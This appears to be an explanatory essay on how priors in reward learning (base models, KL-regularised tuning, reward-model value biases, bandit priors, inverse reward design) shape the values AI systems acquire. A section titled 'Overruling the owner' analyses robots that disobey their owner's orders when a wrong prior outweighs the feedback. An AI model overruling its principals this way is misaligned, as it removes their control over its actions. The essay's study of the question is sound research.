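The base model has another role when developers use a finished reward model to train an assistant. If they only maximised the reward, the ideal assistant would give the single highest-scoring response every time. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, and look for the assistant $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

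The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if the assistant gives every response the same probability as the base model, and it grows as the two move apart. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The best solution is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. This follows because the quantity to be maximised equals $\beta \log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Only the second term depends on $\pi$, and it is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$.

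Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the solution has the form of Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, the exponential of the reward takes the place of the evidence, and the tuned model is the posterior. This prior is over responses, whereas $P(R)$ in the living room example was over reward functions.

Suppose someone asks a model to name the greatest thing ever, and the only possible answers are "love" and "freedom". The reward for "freedom" is higher by 1, and the penalty weight $\beta$ is 1. If the base model says "freedom" 25% of the time, the tuned model will say it 48% of the time. If the base model says it 75% of the time, the tuned model will say it 89% of the time. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.25 raises the tuned model's figures to 95% and 99%, because a smaller penalty gives the reward more influence relative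 to the prior. An answer that is a million times less likely than another under the base model needs a reward $13.8\beta$ higher to become equally likely after tuning.

Korbak and colleagues take the reward as given. In practice, the reward model also began as a language model, so a base model's leanings can affect the assistant through both $\pi_{\text{base}}$ and $r$.

### What pretraining saves in feedback

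Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) made an early attempt to reduce the feedback that reward models need. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, they added a stage between ordinary pretraining and training on the comparisons they cared about. In this stage, the model learned from millions of pairs of texts that people had already judged for other reasons: Stack Exchange answers, Reddit comments, and Wikipedia passages before and after editors removed vandalism. They then trained the model on small datasets about summaries, common sense and ethics.

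With 500 comparisons from the new dataset, the extra stage clearly improved accuracy for models with more than about a billion parameters, but it didn't seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 comparisons, the large models still benefited, but less. The public data often had little obvious similarity to the new task.

A more specific prior transferred less well. In one version, the model learned to rank the public texts as people had. In another, each text was labelled "good" or "bad", and the model only had to recognise whether the label was correct. The second version was about 5 percentage points more accurate after 500 new comparisons and 2 points after 5,000. The qualities that make a Reddit comment popular differ from those that make a summary good, and Askell and colleagues suggest that the first version had learned an ordering that the new feedback then had to "unscramble".

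They also found that when there is very little data, putting examples in a language model's prompt can work better than retraining it. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) apply this idea to reward models in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*. Their model, ICRM, is given a few example comparisons in its prompt and scores new responses to match the preferences in them. They built versions from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, two families of open models, and trained them on a general dataset of comparisons to use such examples.

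The table shows the accuracy of the Qwen version on RM-Bench, a test that covers chat, safety, code and maths.

| Reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ICRM, 1 example | 60.5% |
| ICRM, 8 examples | 67.6% |
| ICRM, 64 examples | 70.8% |
| Ordinary reward model trained on the same dataset | 70.2% |

ICRM needed 64 examples to match a reward model that used none, so it doesn't reduce the feedback needed from someone with ordinary preferences. Its advantage is that it can follow different preferences without the retraining an ordinary reward model would need. When the examples showed reversed preferences, ICRM followed them on up to 89% of new pairs, even if that meant choosing the more harmful or dishonest response. ICRM can also follow a mixture of ordinary and reversed preferences. Hong and colleagues tested this on moral dilemmas by varying the share of reversed examples from none to all.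 With 64 examples, the share of ICRM's choices that followed the reversed preference differed from the share of reversed examples by 7.6 percentage points on average.

ICRM does have a stated prior. For each pair of responses, it treats every probability of preferring one to the other as equally likely beforehand. In the version they used for most tests, the ideal output in training for a pair with $N$ examples in the prompt gives the preferred response a probability of

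$$\frac{1 + 10N}{2 + 10N}$$

This is 92% with one example and 99.4% with 16. The prior acts like one imaginary vote for each response, which stops the model from becoming completely certain. In a test with 32 examples, removing the penalty that enforces this prior raised the average error in following mixtures from 10 to 25 percentage points.

But this stated prior covers only a small part of what the model assumes. ICRM can learn from a few examples because pretraining and the general dataset have already taught it what the examples might have in common. Hong and colleagues started from models without chat training to avoid biased preferences from that stage, but this doesn't remove any preferences that come from pretraining itself. Results also differed between the two base models. With the same number of examples, the Qwen version consistently achieved a better trade-off between answering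 harmless requests and refusing harmful ones.

### Why human-like representations help

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested what makes a representation useful for learning values. They wrote descriptions of 50 actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or refusing to pay a taxi driver. For each of ten qualities, including morality, honesty and compassion, 20 people rated every action from 0 to 100. Other participants judged how similar the actions were to one another.

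A simple learner then received a table of similarities from one of 20 language models. It spent 1,000 rounds choosing among 25 of the actions and seeing their ratings, then chose among the other 25 without feedback. If the table puts stealing a quarter close to cheating a taxi driver, a bad rating for one leads the learner to expect a bad rating for the other.

The more closely a language model's similarities matched people's, the better the learner usually chose among the new actions. The correlation was 0.63 for morality, and the same pattern held for eight of the other nine qualities. The exception was difficulty, perhaps because it depends more on who is doing the action.

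Wynn and colleagues also replaced people's similarity judgments with a table based only on the length of each description. The learner's choices among new actions then had an average morality rating of 51.6, compared with 71.3 when it used people's judgments. It chose actions rated below 50 about 438 times in 1,000 rounds, compared with 18 times using people's judgments. But when the reward was the length of the description, the length table worked better during the learning phase. Human-like similarities therefore don't help with everything, but they help with values because people tend to give similar ratings to actions they see as similar.

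All 50 actions came from one part of an ethics dataset, and the ratings were averages from English-speaking Americans. The study therefore shows that these representations help a learner predict widely shared judgments, but it does not show that they help it learn how one person's judgments differ from the average.

Tests of actual reward models suggest that pretraining favours some values over others. In principle, it could reduce the feedback needed without doing so, if it supplied only a table of similarities. Like an assumption of sparsity or smoothness, such a table works just as well if every rating is reversed.

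### "Freedom" and "love"

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced exhaustive token search. Tokens are the words, word fragments and symbols that a language model reads and writes. The researchers had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the complete answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models based on Llama 3 scored about 128,000 tokens, and those based on Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, scored 256,000. A complete ranking can reveal preferences that nobody thought to ask about, so the search is also useful in audits.

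One developer trained two reward models on the same comparisons, one based on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "love", and the Llama-based model to variants of "freedom". Across ten reward models, the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how differently they ranked tokens.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, measured this difference with word lists from psychology that experts had compiled and validated to study how people write. One list covers agency, which concerns pursuing one's own goals, with words like "success" and "capability". Another covers communion, which concerns relationships, with words like "family" and "friends". The researchers had the same ten reward models, six based on Llama and four on Gemma, score the nouns on these lists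 instead of every token. They used 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

When prompted for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed when the models were prompted for the worst thing, so it is unlikely that they simply gave certain words high scores whatever the prompt. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations. If the rankings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen Llama ranking of agency words would be higher than a randomly chosen Gemma one about 61% of the time.

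The differences were clearer at the top of the rankings. The table shows how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens, on average, belonged to each list.

| | Gemma-based | Llama-based |
|---|---|---|
| Communion | 5 | 3.67 |
| Agency | 0 | 2.33 |

Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their favourites. They lean towards agency only in comparison with Gemma.

The researchers also used word lists for five moral concerns. When the question was about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may have more to do with the words than with values.

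The evidence comes from ten models and 54 prompts, but neither set is very varied. The prompts are 27 wordings of each of two questions, and three developers trained eight of the models. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based models has more than 8 billion, so this comparison alone can't separate the effect of model family from that of model size.

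One-word answers are also unlike the conversations that reward models are trained on, which can change the results a lot. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), five reward models scored 42% to 59% on questions about which of two situations is more pleasant, but 69% to 79% when the researchers reworded the instructions. Two findings support the token search. Christian and colleagues found the same pattern across their rewordings, and the 2025 study found similar preferences in longer answers. Still, a high score for the word "freedom" doesn't show how a model would score advice to someone deciding whether to leave home or care for a sick parent.

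### Tracing the difference to the base models

If the preferences came from the base models, they should be visible before any reward training. Christian and colleagues measured the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 of the nouns as answers to the same prompts. Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, and as before, the pattern reversed when the prompts asked for the worst thing. This held for both the chat versions and the versions that had received only pretraining.

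They then used the formula for the tuned model in reverse. Any two language models $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ imply a reward function that would turn the first into the second:

$$r_{1\to2}(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. With Gemma as $\pi_1$ and Llama as $\pi_2$, the highest-scoring tokens are the answers that training would have to encourage most to make Gemma answer like Llama.

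The raw log ratio gives too much weight to tokens that neither model is likely to use. If one model gives a meaningless symbol a probability of one in a trillion and the other gives it one in a billion, the log ratio is 6.9. A word with probabilities of 10% and 50% gets only 1.6, although anyone using the models would notice the difference. The researchers therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which gives 0.48 for the word and almost zero for the symbol.

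To check this measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten specific words, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". The measure ranked all ten as the largest differences between the copy and the original, at least when the prompt used the training format.

In the comparison of the original Gemma with Llama, "Freedom" ranked first out of 85,517 shared tokens, and "Love" ranked second to last, ahead of only a symbol for bold text. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of three Gemma and seven Llama chat models, which had between 1 and 70 billion parameters. Model size is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the families, although the gap generally grew with size. However, the 21 results all come from a single prompt, and they aren't independent because models in a family share much of their training.

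### How long the difference lasts

The best evidence that reward models inherit these preferences comes from models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They started from the chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and trained both on the same comparisons with the same settings. One dataset, Skywork, had about 77,000 comparisons, and they took samples of 13,000 to 106,000 from another, Unified Feedback.

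With the Skywork data, the gap between the two reward models narrowed over the first 4,000 of about 9,600 training steps, or about 64,000 comparisons per model. After that, the rankings settled and the remaining gap persisted. As the feedback moved the models towards each other, the Gemma-based model raised its score for "choice" and lowered those for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered that for "decision".

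The table shows how the gap at the end of training depended on the models and the amount of data.

| Base models compared | Comparisons | Gap in agency and communion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 77,000 | Remained |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Largely mitigated |
| Qwen and Llama | 106,000 | Remained |
| Llama and Gemma, trained by another team | More than 630,000 | Remained large |

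The researchers conclude that reducing the difference between Llama and Gemma takes about 100,000 comparisons or more. This conclusion doesn't carry over to other base models. A reward model based on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma's, and its gap seemed to widen during training with the Skywork data.

The last row may reflect the training method as well as the amount of data. The other team used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its preferences. The researchers' own runs used low-rank adaptation, which trains small additions to the original weights without changing them. This may also have made the base model's influence last longer, and training all the weights might remove more of the difference.

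The figure of 100,000 also refers to general feedback about chatbot responses, most of which probably had nothing to do with love or freedom. Feedback aimed at a particular preference can work much faster, though developers can only aim it at preferences they know about. The copy of Gemma that answered with words like "obedience" learned to do so from 360 examples, repeated 50 times. It was a language model trained to give certain answers, not a reward model learning from comparisons, but it shows that a base model's preferences aren't fixed.

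Because the two reward models received the same feedback, the difference between them must come mainly from the language models they were built from. As with the two robots that disagreed about the novel, the difference doesn't show which one was wrong. The experiments also don't explain how a preference passes from a language model's word probabilities into a reward model that no longer predicts words, a question Christian and colleagues leave to future work.

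They trained only models with 2 or 3 billion parameters and studied only two dimensions of value in detail, agency and communion. A base model could affect many other dimensions, and feedback that removes one difference may leave the rest. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses a similar design to look for other biases, comparing larger reward models that share a training process but have different base models. It mainly tests them on reasoning and knowledge questions, so it doesn't directly repeat the test of agency and communion.

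### Assistants that inherit preferences too

A separate study found a lasting effect of the base model in assistants. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, gave models short stories in which someone has to comment on a friend's cake, poem or presentation. The story states what the speaker really thinks, from one to five stars, and the model picks one of eight remarks, such as "not amazing". The researchers then inferred what the model was trying to achieve, using a formula that psychologists had developed to explain polite speech:

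$$U = \omega_{\text{inf}}\,U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}\,U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}\,U_{\text{pre}}$$

The three terms stand for giving accurate information, making the listener feel good, and appearing to strike a certain balance between the two. The formula assumes noisy-rational choice among the remarks, with $U$ as the reward.

They trained eight assistants, one for each combination of two base models (Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B), two feedback datasets and two training methods. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. Assistants trained on the dataset that emphasised truthfulness and following instructions put more weight on information than those trained on the one that emphasised harmlessness. Feedback changed the assistants built on both models, but those based on Qwen continued to put more weight on information, and less on appearances, than those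 based on Llama.

One of the training methods used the same reward model for every assistant, so any difference that remained under this method must have come from the assistants' own starting points, represented by $\pi_{\text{base}}$ in the formula for the tuned model. The balance between honesty and kindness that the assistants' responses seemed meant to project ended up about the same for both base models under this method, but it stayed different under the other method, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Each assistant made only one pass through the comparisons, so longer training might have reduced the other differences as well.

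Both studies found that the base model's influence lasts, but their results for Qwen differ. As the base of a reward model, Qwen favoured words about relationships more than Llama did, but as the base of an assistant, it put more weight on information and somewhat less on the listener's feelings. The models differed in size and the tests were very different, so both results may be correct. But a developer who chose Qwen because its reward model scored "love" highly could end up with a blunter assistant.

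## When feedback corrects a wrong prior and when it does not

People often answer worries about priors by saying that enough feedback will outweigh any of them. This is often true of bandit algorithms, which observe only the reward of the option they choose. *Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* (Prevost, Mathieu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual result for Bayesian versions, which is that the prior's influence fades as data accumulate.

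In simple cases this happens quickly. Take the robot with 1,024 candidate rewards, which gave its favourite 90% and each of the others 1 in 10,230. If one of the others is the true reward, the odds against it relative to the favourite are 0.9 × 10,230, or about 9,200 to 1. Suppose the robot asks questions on which the two rewards predict different answers, and the owner's answer matches the true reward 80% of the time. Each matching answer divides the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each slip multiplies them by 4. The logarithm of the odds therefore falls on average by

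$$0.8\ln 4 - 0.2\ln 4 \approx 0.83$$

per answer. Since $\ln 9{,}200 \approx 9.1$, the two rewards draw level after about 11 answers. Luck makes a difference, and the true reward is ahead 62% of the time after 11 answers and 91% of the time after 20.

Odds a million times longer would add only about 17 answers. The owner's accuracy matters much more.

| Share of answers that match the true reward | Answers needed to draw level |
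|---|---|
| 95% | 4 |
| 80% | 11 |
| 60% | 113 |
| 55% | 455 |

These figures count only answers that distinguish the two rewards. If one question in ten does so, 11 answers become 110 questions.

### When the true reward isn't a candidate

No number of answers can raise a probability of zero. According to *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, the posterior usually settles instead on the candidate whose predictions are closest to the real answers.

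Which conclusion counts as "closest" depends on the questions the learner asked. That is why the robot with only nearness on its list moved from "near" to "no preference" when its questions changed. Neither conclusion would have helped an owner who wanted things in view.

Even this weak guarantee can fail. The same paper constructs a case where the posterior never settles on the closest candidate, even though the prior gave that candidate substantial probability. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) notes that theorems ruling out this failure generally need stronger conditions than theorems for a correct model.

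### A feature that training never showed

Feedback can also fail to identify the true reward even when it is on the list. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot that drives to a target. She prefers dirt paths to grass, and her training maps contain only dirt paths, grass and targets. The robot later encounters a map with lava. Alice's reward function includes no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows it literally may drive straight through.

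Their method, inverse reward design, treats the reward function Alice wrote as evidence of what she wants. It assumes that she is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to behaviour she values on the training maps:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi}$$

Here $\tilde w$ is the set of weights Alice wrote and $w$ is her true set. The vector $\tilde\phi$ records how much of each terrain the robot crosses in training when it follows $\tilde w$, and $\beta$ represents how good she is at writing rewards. The training maps have no lava, so its entry in $\tilde\phi$ is zero whatever Alice writes. Her true weight on lava therefore drops out of the formula, including the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The reward function she wrote is equally probable whether she hates lava or loves it. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior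 for the lava weight is the same as its prior. This is another case of partial identifiability, caused by the choice of training maps.

The robot now represents its uncertainty about lava, but it also has to account for that uncertainty when it plans. In an invented example, each square carries a time penalty of 0.1. The short route has six squares, two of them lava, and the detour has ten squares of dirt. The prior gives equal probability to lava weights of −1, 0 and 1.

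| Route | Lava is −1 | Lava is 0 | Lava is 1 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | −2.6 | −0.6 | 1.4 | −0.6 | −2.6 |
| Detour | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

A robot that maximises expected reward takes the short route, like the literal robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample reward functions from the posterior and choose the route with the highest worst-case reward across the sample, which is the detour. In their simulations, this robot entered lava much less often than the literal one, even when Alice had no lava detector and trained her reward function on raw sensor readings. It struggled more when she wrote her reward function for the output of a terrain classifier that had not been trained on lava and could mistake it for the target.

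The cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar things that Alice would like, such as a giant pot of gold. Its caution depends on the prior. If the prior allowed only lava weights between −0.1 and 0.1, the short route's worst case would be −0.8, and the cautious robot would drive through the lava too.

Worst-case planning adds another assumption, because the designer has to decide what counts as zero reward. If one action is defined as zero, the robot takes a different action only if it is better under every sampled reward, so the zero action becomes the default. This default might be staying put or behaving as in training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results with the training default, but they expect the best choice to depend on the situation.

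*Inverse Reward Design* also predicts that asking the designer follow-up questions will be the key to using the posterior well. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) builds on this method and also has to start with a prior over the true reward.

### Questions that look pointless

A learner that chooses its own questions uses its prior to decide which to ask. Suppose the true reward has a probability of 1 in 10,230 and is the only candidate that predicts a different answer to one question, such as whether a robot's owner minds things being put in drawers. By the measure of information from Bıyık and colleagues, that question is worth 0.00012 bits, compared with 0.10 bits for one that tests the most probable candidate against all the others.

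The robot will recover if the answers to its other questions show that its favourite is wrong. But if the favourite and the true reward predict the same answers to all of those questions, the odds between the two never change, and the value of the drawer question never rises above 0.00013 bits. If the designer ends the session when no question is worth at least 0.001 bits, the robot never asks about drawers and finishes almost certain of its favourite.

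Bandit algorithms face the same problem because each choice also determines what they observe. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) studies this situation in general. Prevost and colleagues show how serious the problem can be. Their algorithm starts with observations from an earlier, similar environment and an allowance for how much the average rewards may have changed. In each round, it picks the option with the highest plausible average reward.

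In one simulation, the best option had a true average reward of 0.6 and the next best had 0.5. The algorithm had 500 old observations of each option and an allowance of 0.05.

| Best option's average in the old data | With allowance | Result over 100,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 0.63 | Learned quickly |
| 0.49 | 0.54 | Still lost less than with no old data |
| 0.40 | 0.45 | Chose the second-best option almost every round |

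The old data in the middle row ranked the two options in the wrong order, but the allowance kept the better one under consideration. In the last row the allowance didn't do this, and a loss of 0.1 per round would add up to nearly 10,000 over the whole run.

Prevost and colleagues note that the influence of a fixed amount of old data eventually fades, but 100,000 rounds weren't enough here. The algorithm's standard for what is plausible loosens only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the wait before it reconsiders a rejected option can grow exponentially with the number of misleading observations. In the calculation with 11 answers, by contrast, the odds shrank exponentially because relevant answers kept arriving.

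The harm was much smaller when another learning algorithm had collected the old data. That algorithm had mostly avoided the option that looked bad, so the data contained few misleading observations of that option.

### Starting from a language model's guesses

*Jump Start or False Start?* (Bayley, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested wrong priors on real people's choices from three surveys, in which Americans chose between hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines, between immigrants to admit, or between holiday destinations. A bandit algorithm first trained on up to 10,000 choices simulated by a language model, then kept learning as it went through the real ones. To make the prior worse, the researchers reversed a share of the simulated choices.

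The table shows how much less regret the algorithm had than one with no prior, for the vaccine survey and GPT-4o. Negative numbers mean the prior increased regret.

| Simulated choices reversed | 1,000 simulated choices | 10,000 simulated choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.8% | 11.5% |
| 30% | 4.2% | 7.5% |
| 40% | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| 50% | −3.9% | −7.8% |
| 70% | −7.9% | −32.4% |

When half the simulated choices are reversed, they contain no information about which vaccines people prefer. They still do harm, because the algorithm treats them as real evidence and starts out confident that the differences between vaccines hardly matter. The harm is twice as large with 10,000 simulated choices as with 1,000.

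Bayley and colleagues also replaced up to 70% of the simulated choices with random ones, and the prior never did worse than no prior. They conclude that random errors are mild. But a random choice between two options matches the original half the time, so replacing 70% reverses only 35%. Judging by the table, reversing 35% still seems just about safe, so the test stopped before harm would be expected.

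The other surveys don't support a general threshold of 30% or 40%. On the immigration survey, even unaltered priors cut regret by less than 2%. On the holiday survey, 3,000 unaltered choices simulated by Qwen 3 increased regret by 2.4%, give or take 1.9 points. So a language model's unaltered guesses can be worse than using no prior, though the harm in these tests was small.

Their theory combines the prior's error and its confidence in one number:

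$$B_0 = \sqrt{(\theta_0 - \theta^*)^\top A_0\,(\theta_0 - \theta^*)}$$

where $\theta_0$ holds the prior's weights, $\theta^*$ the true weights, and $A_0$ grows in proportion to the amount of simulated data. With ten times as much data, the same error counts about 3.2 times as much. If $B_0$ is smaller than the corresponding number for a learner with no prior, the theory guarantees a better limit on regret. With 10,000 simulated choices, ranking the four language models by estimated $B_0$ gave exactly the same order as ranking them by regret saved, in all three surveys. However, the estimate required the real answers, which a new service doesn't have.

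### How strong to make the prior

Designers who can't tell in advance whether a prior is right can still limit its strength. *ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) measures the trade-off in choosing that strength, using a system that decides which of three language models should answer each request. The system learns from another model's quality scores, so no human values are involved, but the learning problem is the same. The prior's strength is the number of imaginary observations it counts for. The table gives median regret over 1,824 requests. Without a prior, median regret was 78.2.

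| Prior | Strength 10 | Strength 100 | Strength 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65.2 | 61.9 | 55.5 |
| Best and worst models swapped | 78.2 | 89.9 | 106.9 |

Raising the prior's strength from 10 to 1,000 gains 9.7 if the prior is accurate and loses 28.7 if it is reversed. If those were the only two possibilities, the stronger prior would be better on average as long as the chance of a reversed prior was below about 25%.

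A prior that was incomplete but not wrong did no harm. Taberner-Miller fitted a prior to maths problems alone, on which all three models do well, and it reduced regret at every prior strength tested. The version without a prior was tuned separately and set to explore more, so the differences may not come from the priors alone.

The system also gives less weight to older information. After 1,000 requests, an observation has about 5% of its original weight, and so does the prior. This limits how long a reversed prior can do damage, but a household robot built this way would also forget what its owner had told it. Without forgetting, a confident prior can last longer because it makes the learner less likely to look for contrary evidence. *Priors Matter* (2025) makes the general point that a learner explores too little when its posterior narrows too fast.

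*Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* (2026) uses a language model's reward predictions as a prior, adding them to the real data and weighting them by how well calibrated they have been so far. With a prompt written for the task, this cut regret by 19% on news recommendation. With a more generic prompt, it increased regret on both tasks tested, so the weighting didn't prevent all the harm.

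### Options with misleading names

When a language model makes the choices itself, nobody sets the strength of its prior. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested three models on a very easy learning problem. Three options always give rewards of 75, 50 and 25, so trying each once is enough to find the best. The researchers varied only the options' names.

In the version shown here, the model recommends clothes to a user. Regret is 0 for always choosing the best option and 1 for always choosing the worst. "Swapped ranks" means the option called "Highest" gave the lowest reward and "Lowest" gave the highest. In the last column, the options were named after types of clothing, and the one that seemed to suit the user best gave the lowest reward.

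| Model | Random names | Correct ranks | Swapped ranks | Misleading clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.56 |

A standard bandit algorithm, which can't use the names, scored 0.15. OLMo's score of 1.00 means that it picked "Highest" every time and got 25, although the other options gave higher rewards. The models explored more when all the rewards were negative, so they may have treated any positive reward as a good result.

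Each condition had only ten runs, and all three models are small. The misleading ranks had little effect on Gemini, and more capable models may do even better. But the clothes misled Gemini too, and that case is closest to reward learning. It corresponds to a user whose taste differs from what their description suggests, and the models often kept recommending items that fit the description.

Warning the models that names could mislead made them explore slightly more, and adding an instruction to explore had a much larger effect. Both changes usually helped when the names were misleading and did harm when they were accurate. Feedback can also fail to change a model's choices for reasons other than names. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), two options called X and Y gave rewards equally often. The models almost always started with X, and at their least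 random settings they switched after only 3% to 9% of losses.

### Overruling the owner

A wrong prior can lead a robot to disobey, as well as to make poor choices and waste questions. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) model a person who gives a robot orders, some of them mistaken. The robot learns from these orders and then does what it estimates the person would like best. They proved that the ideal robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and that it can do better only by sometimes disobeying. As it learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person.

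The proof assumes that the robot's prior and choice model are correct. Suppose instead that the robot starts by giving 90% probability to the wrong reward, and that the true reward is the only candidate that favours what the owner is asking for. If the robot treats each order as an answer that is right 80% of the time, and the stakes are equal either way, it overrules the first six orders and obeys the seventh. Even seven is optimistic, because the calculation treats each repetition as new evidence.

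Milli and colleagues found that a robot defers more at the start if it has no prior and acts on whichever reward best fits the orders so far. Such a robot follows the first order if any reward it can represent would make that order the best action. A robot that averages over its posterior may not, because its prior can outweigh the order. Dropping the prior therefore makes the robot more obedient early on, but the robot then needs more feedback than it would with a good prior.

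Feedback doesn't help if the robot's list of features is too short. Milli and colleagues found that robots with missing features obey less than they should, while robots with irrelevant extra ones obey more, so they recommend erring towards a longer list. They also suggest checking how the robot responds to the first order. A robot without a prior should nearly always obey it, so one that often refuses is probably missing a feature and should defer to the person.

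The robot that models only nearness would pass this check. Its owner first asks it to put things on the coffee table, and it obeys. The owner then asks it to put the novel on the open shelf across the room instead of in the drawer beside the sofa. The drawer scores higher than the shelf under one of the robot's two candidate rewards and the same under the other. The drawer therefore keeps the higher expected reward however often the owner asks for the shelf, and the robot puts the novel in the drawer.

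## Whose values a prior contains and who has approved them

The robot kept putting the novel in the drawer because its designer had left visibility off a list. The designer may have had no opinion about whether people like to see their books, and the owner never saw the list. The omission may still have given the robot a value that nobody vetted. A value is unvetted if it meets three tests: it changes what the system does, nobody stated it, and nobody entitled to decide approved it.

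| Prior | Does it change behaviour? | Did anyone state it? | Did anyone entitled approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature list without visibility | Yes, the novel goes in the drawer | The list, but not the omission | Not the owner |
| Choice model without present bias | Yes, the learner favours films over the report | The formula, but not what it implies about evenings | Not the student |
| Task family with fixed terrain costs | Yes, the agent avoids grass | Yes, in the published costs | Not the future users |
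| Population prior from pooled ratings | Yes, the chatbot flatters more | No | People liked the conversations, but nobody asked them about flattery |
| Base model | Yes, "freedom" or "love" ranks first | No | No |

By this definition, the terrain costs count as vetted, because the researchers published them and anyone can object. The term "unvetted" fits base models best. Christian and colleagues conclude that developers who choose a base model are choosing values as much as performance, but a developer can't disclose a model's preference for words about agency or communion until someone has found it.

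The answers can change over time. Whether the owner minded a broken vase or a badly placed one didn't matter until the robot moved to a home with a cat. Who is entitled to decide also varies. Owners can decide where their own novels go, but visitors have some say in how close the robot comes when carrying hot coffee past them.

Some methods start from values that people have named. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of values drawn up before the learning starts. The list makes the values explicit, but whether anyone has approved them depends on who wrote it.

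### If no prior can be neutral

Even a uniform prior over rewards favours some behaviours, as the hallway with two doors showed, so a designer can't avoid the problem by trying to keep values out of the prior. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that a moderate view is still a political view and that staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger.

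They think developers should still try to get closer to neutrality, and suggest eight ways to do so. A model could refuse to answer, present every reasonable view, or label its own bias. People could also choose among models with different leanings. Each option has a drawback. For example, a biased answer can still persuade someone who has read the label.

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, also favour disclosure and choice. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, then asked each model how favourable its own description was. American models answering in English were more positive about Hong Kong opposition politicians than Chinese models answering in Chinese. Models from the same country also differed. Google's model, for example, was more favourable to progressive figures than xAI's.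 Because each model rated its own text, some of these differences may come from the ratings rather than the descriptions.

Buyl and colleagues warn that a government that enforces neutrality also gets to define it. They prefer rules that make developers disclose their design choices and that prevent a few models from dominating. Such rules help people who choose their own chatbot more than people whose employer or school chooses one for them.

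### Values that most people share

A more optimistic view is that models trained on human writing absorb values that most people share, which makes them a better starting point than a blank learner. For example, hardly anyone would object to a prior that people don't want scorpions in their bedrooms. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) comes close to this view. It tries to draw moral judgments out of pretrained models without human labels and cites evidence that these models already have much of the ability that people credit to later training.

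Wynn and colleagues offer some support. They asked language models to rate the morality of actions, and models whose similarity judgments were closer to people's tended to give more human-like ratings. The relationship was weak: the correlation between a model's agreement with people on similarity and the error in its moral ratings was −0.149, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in error.

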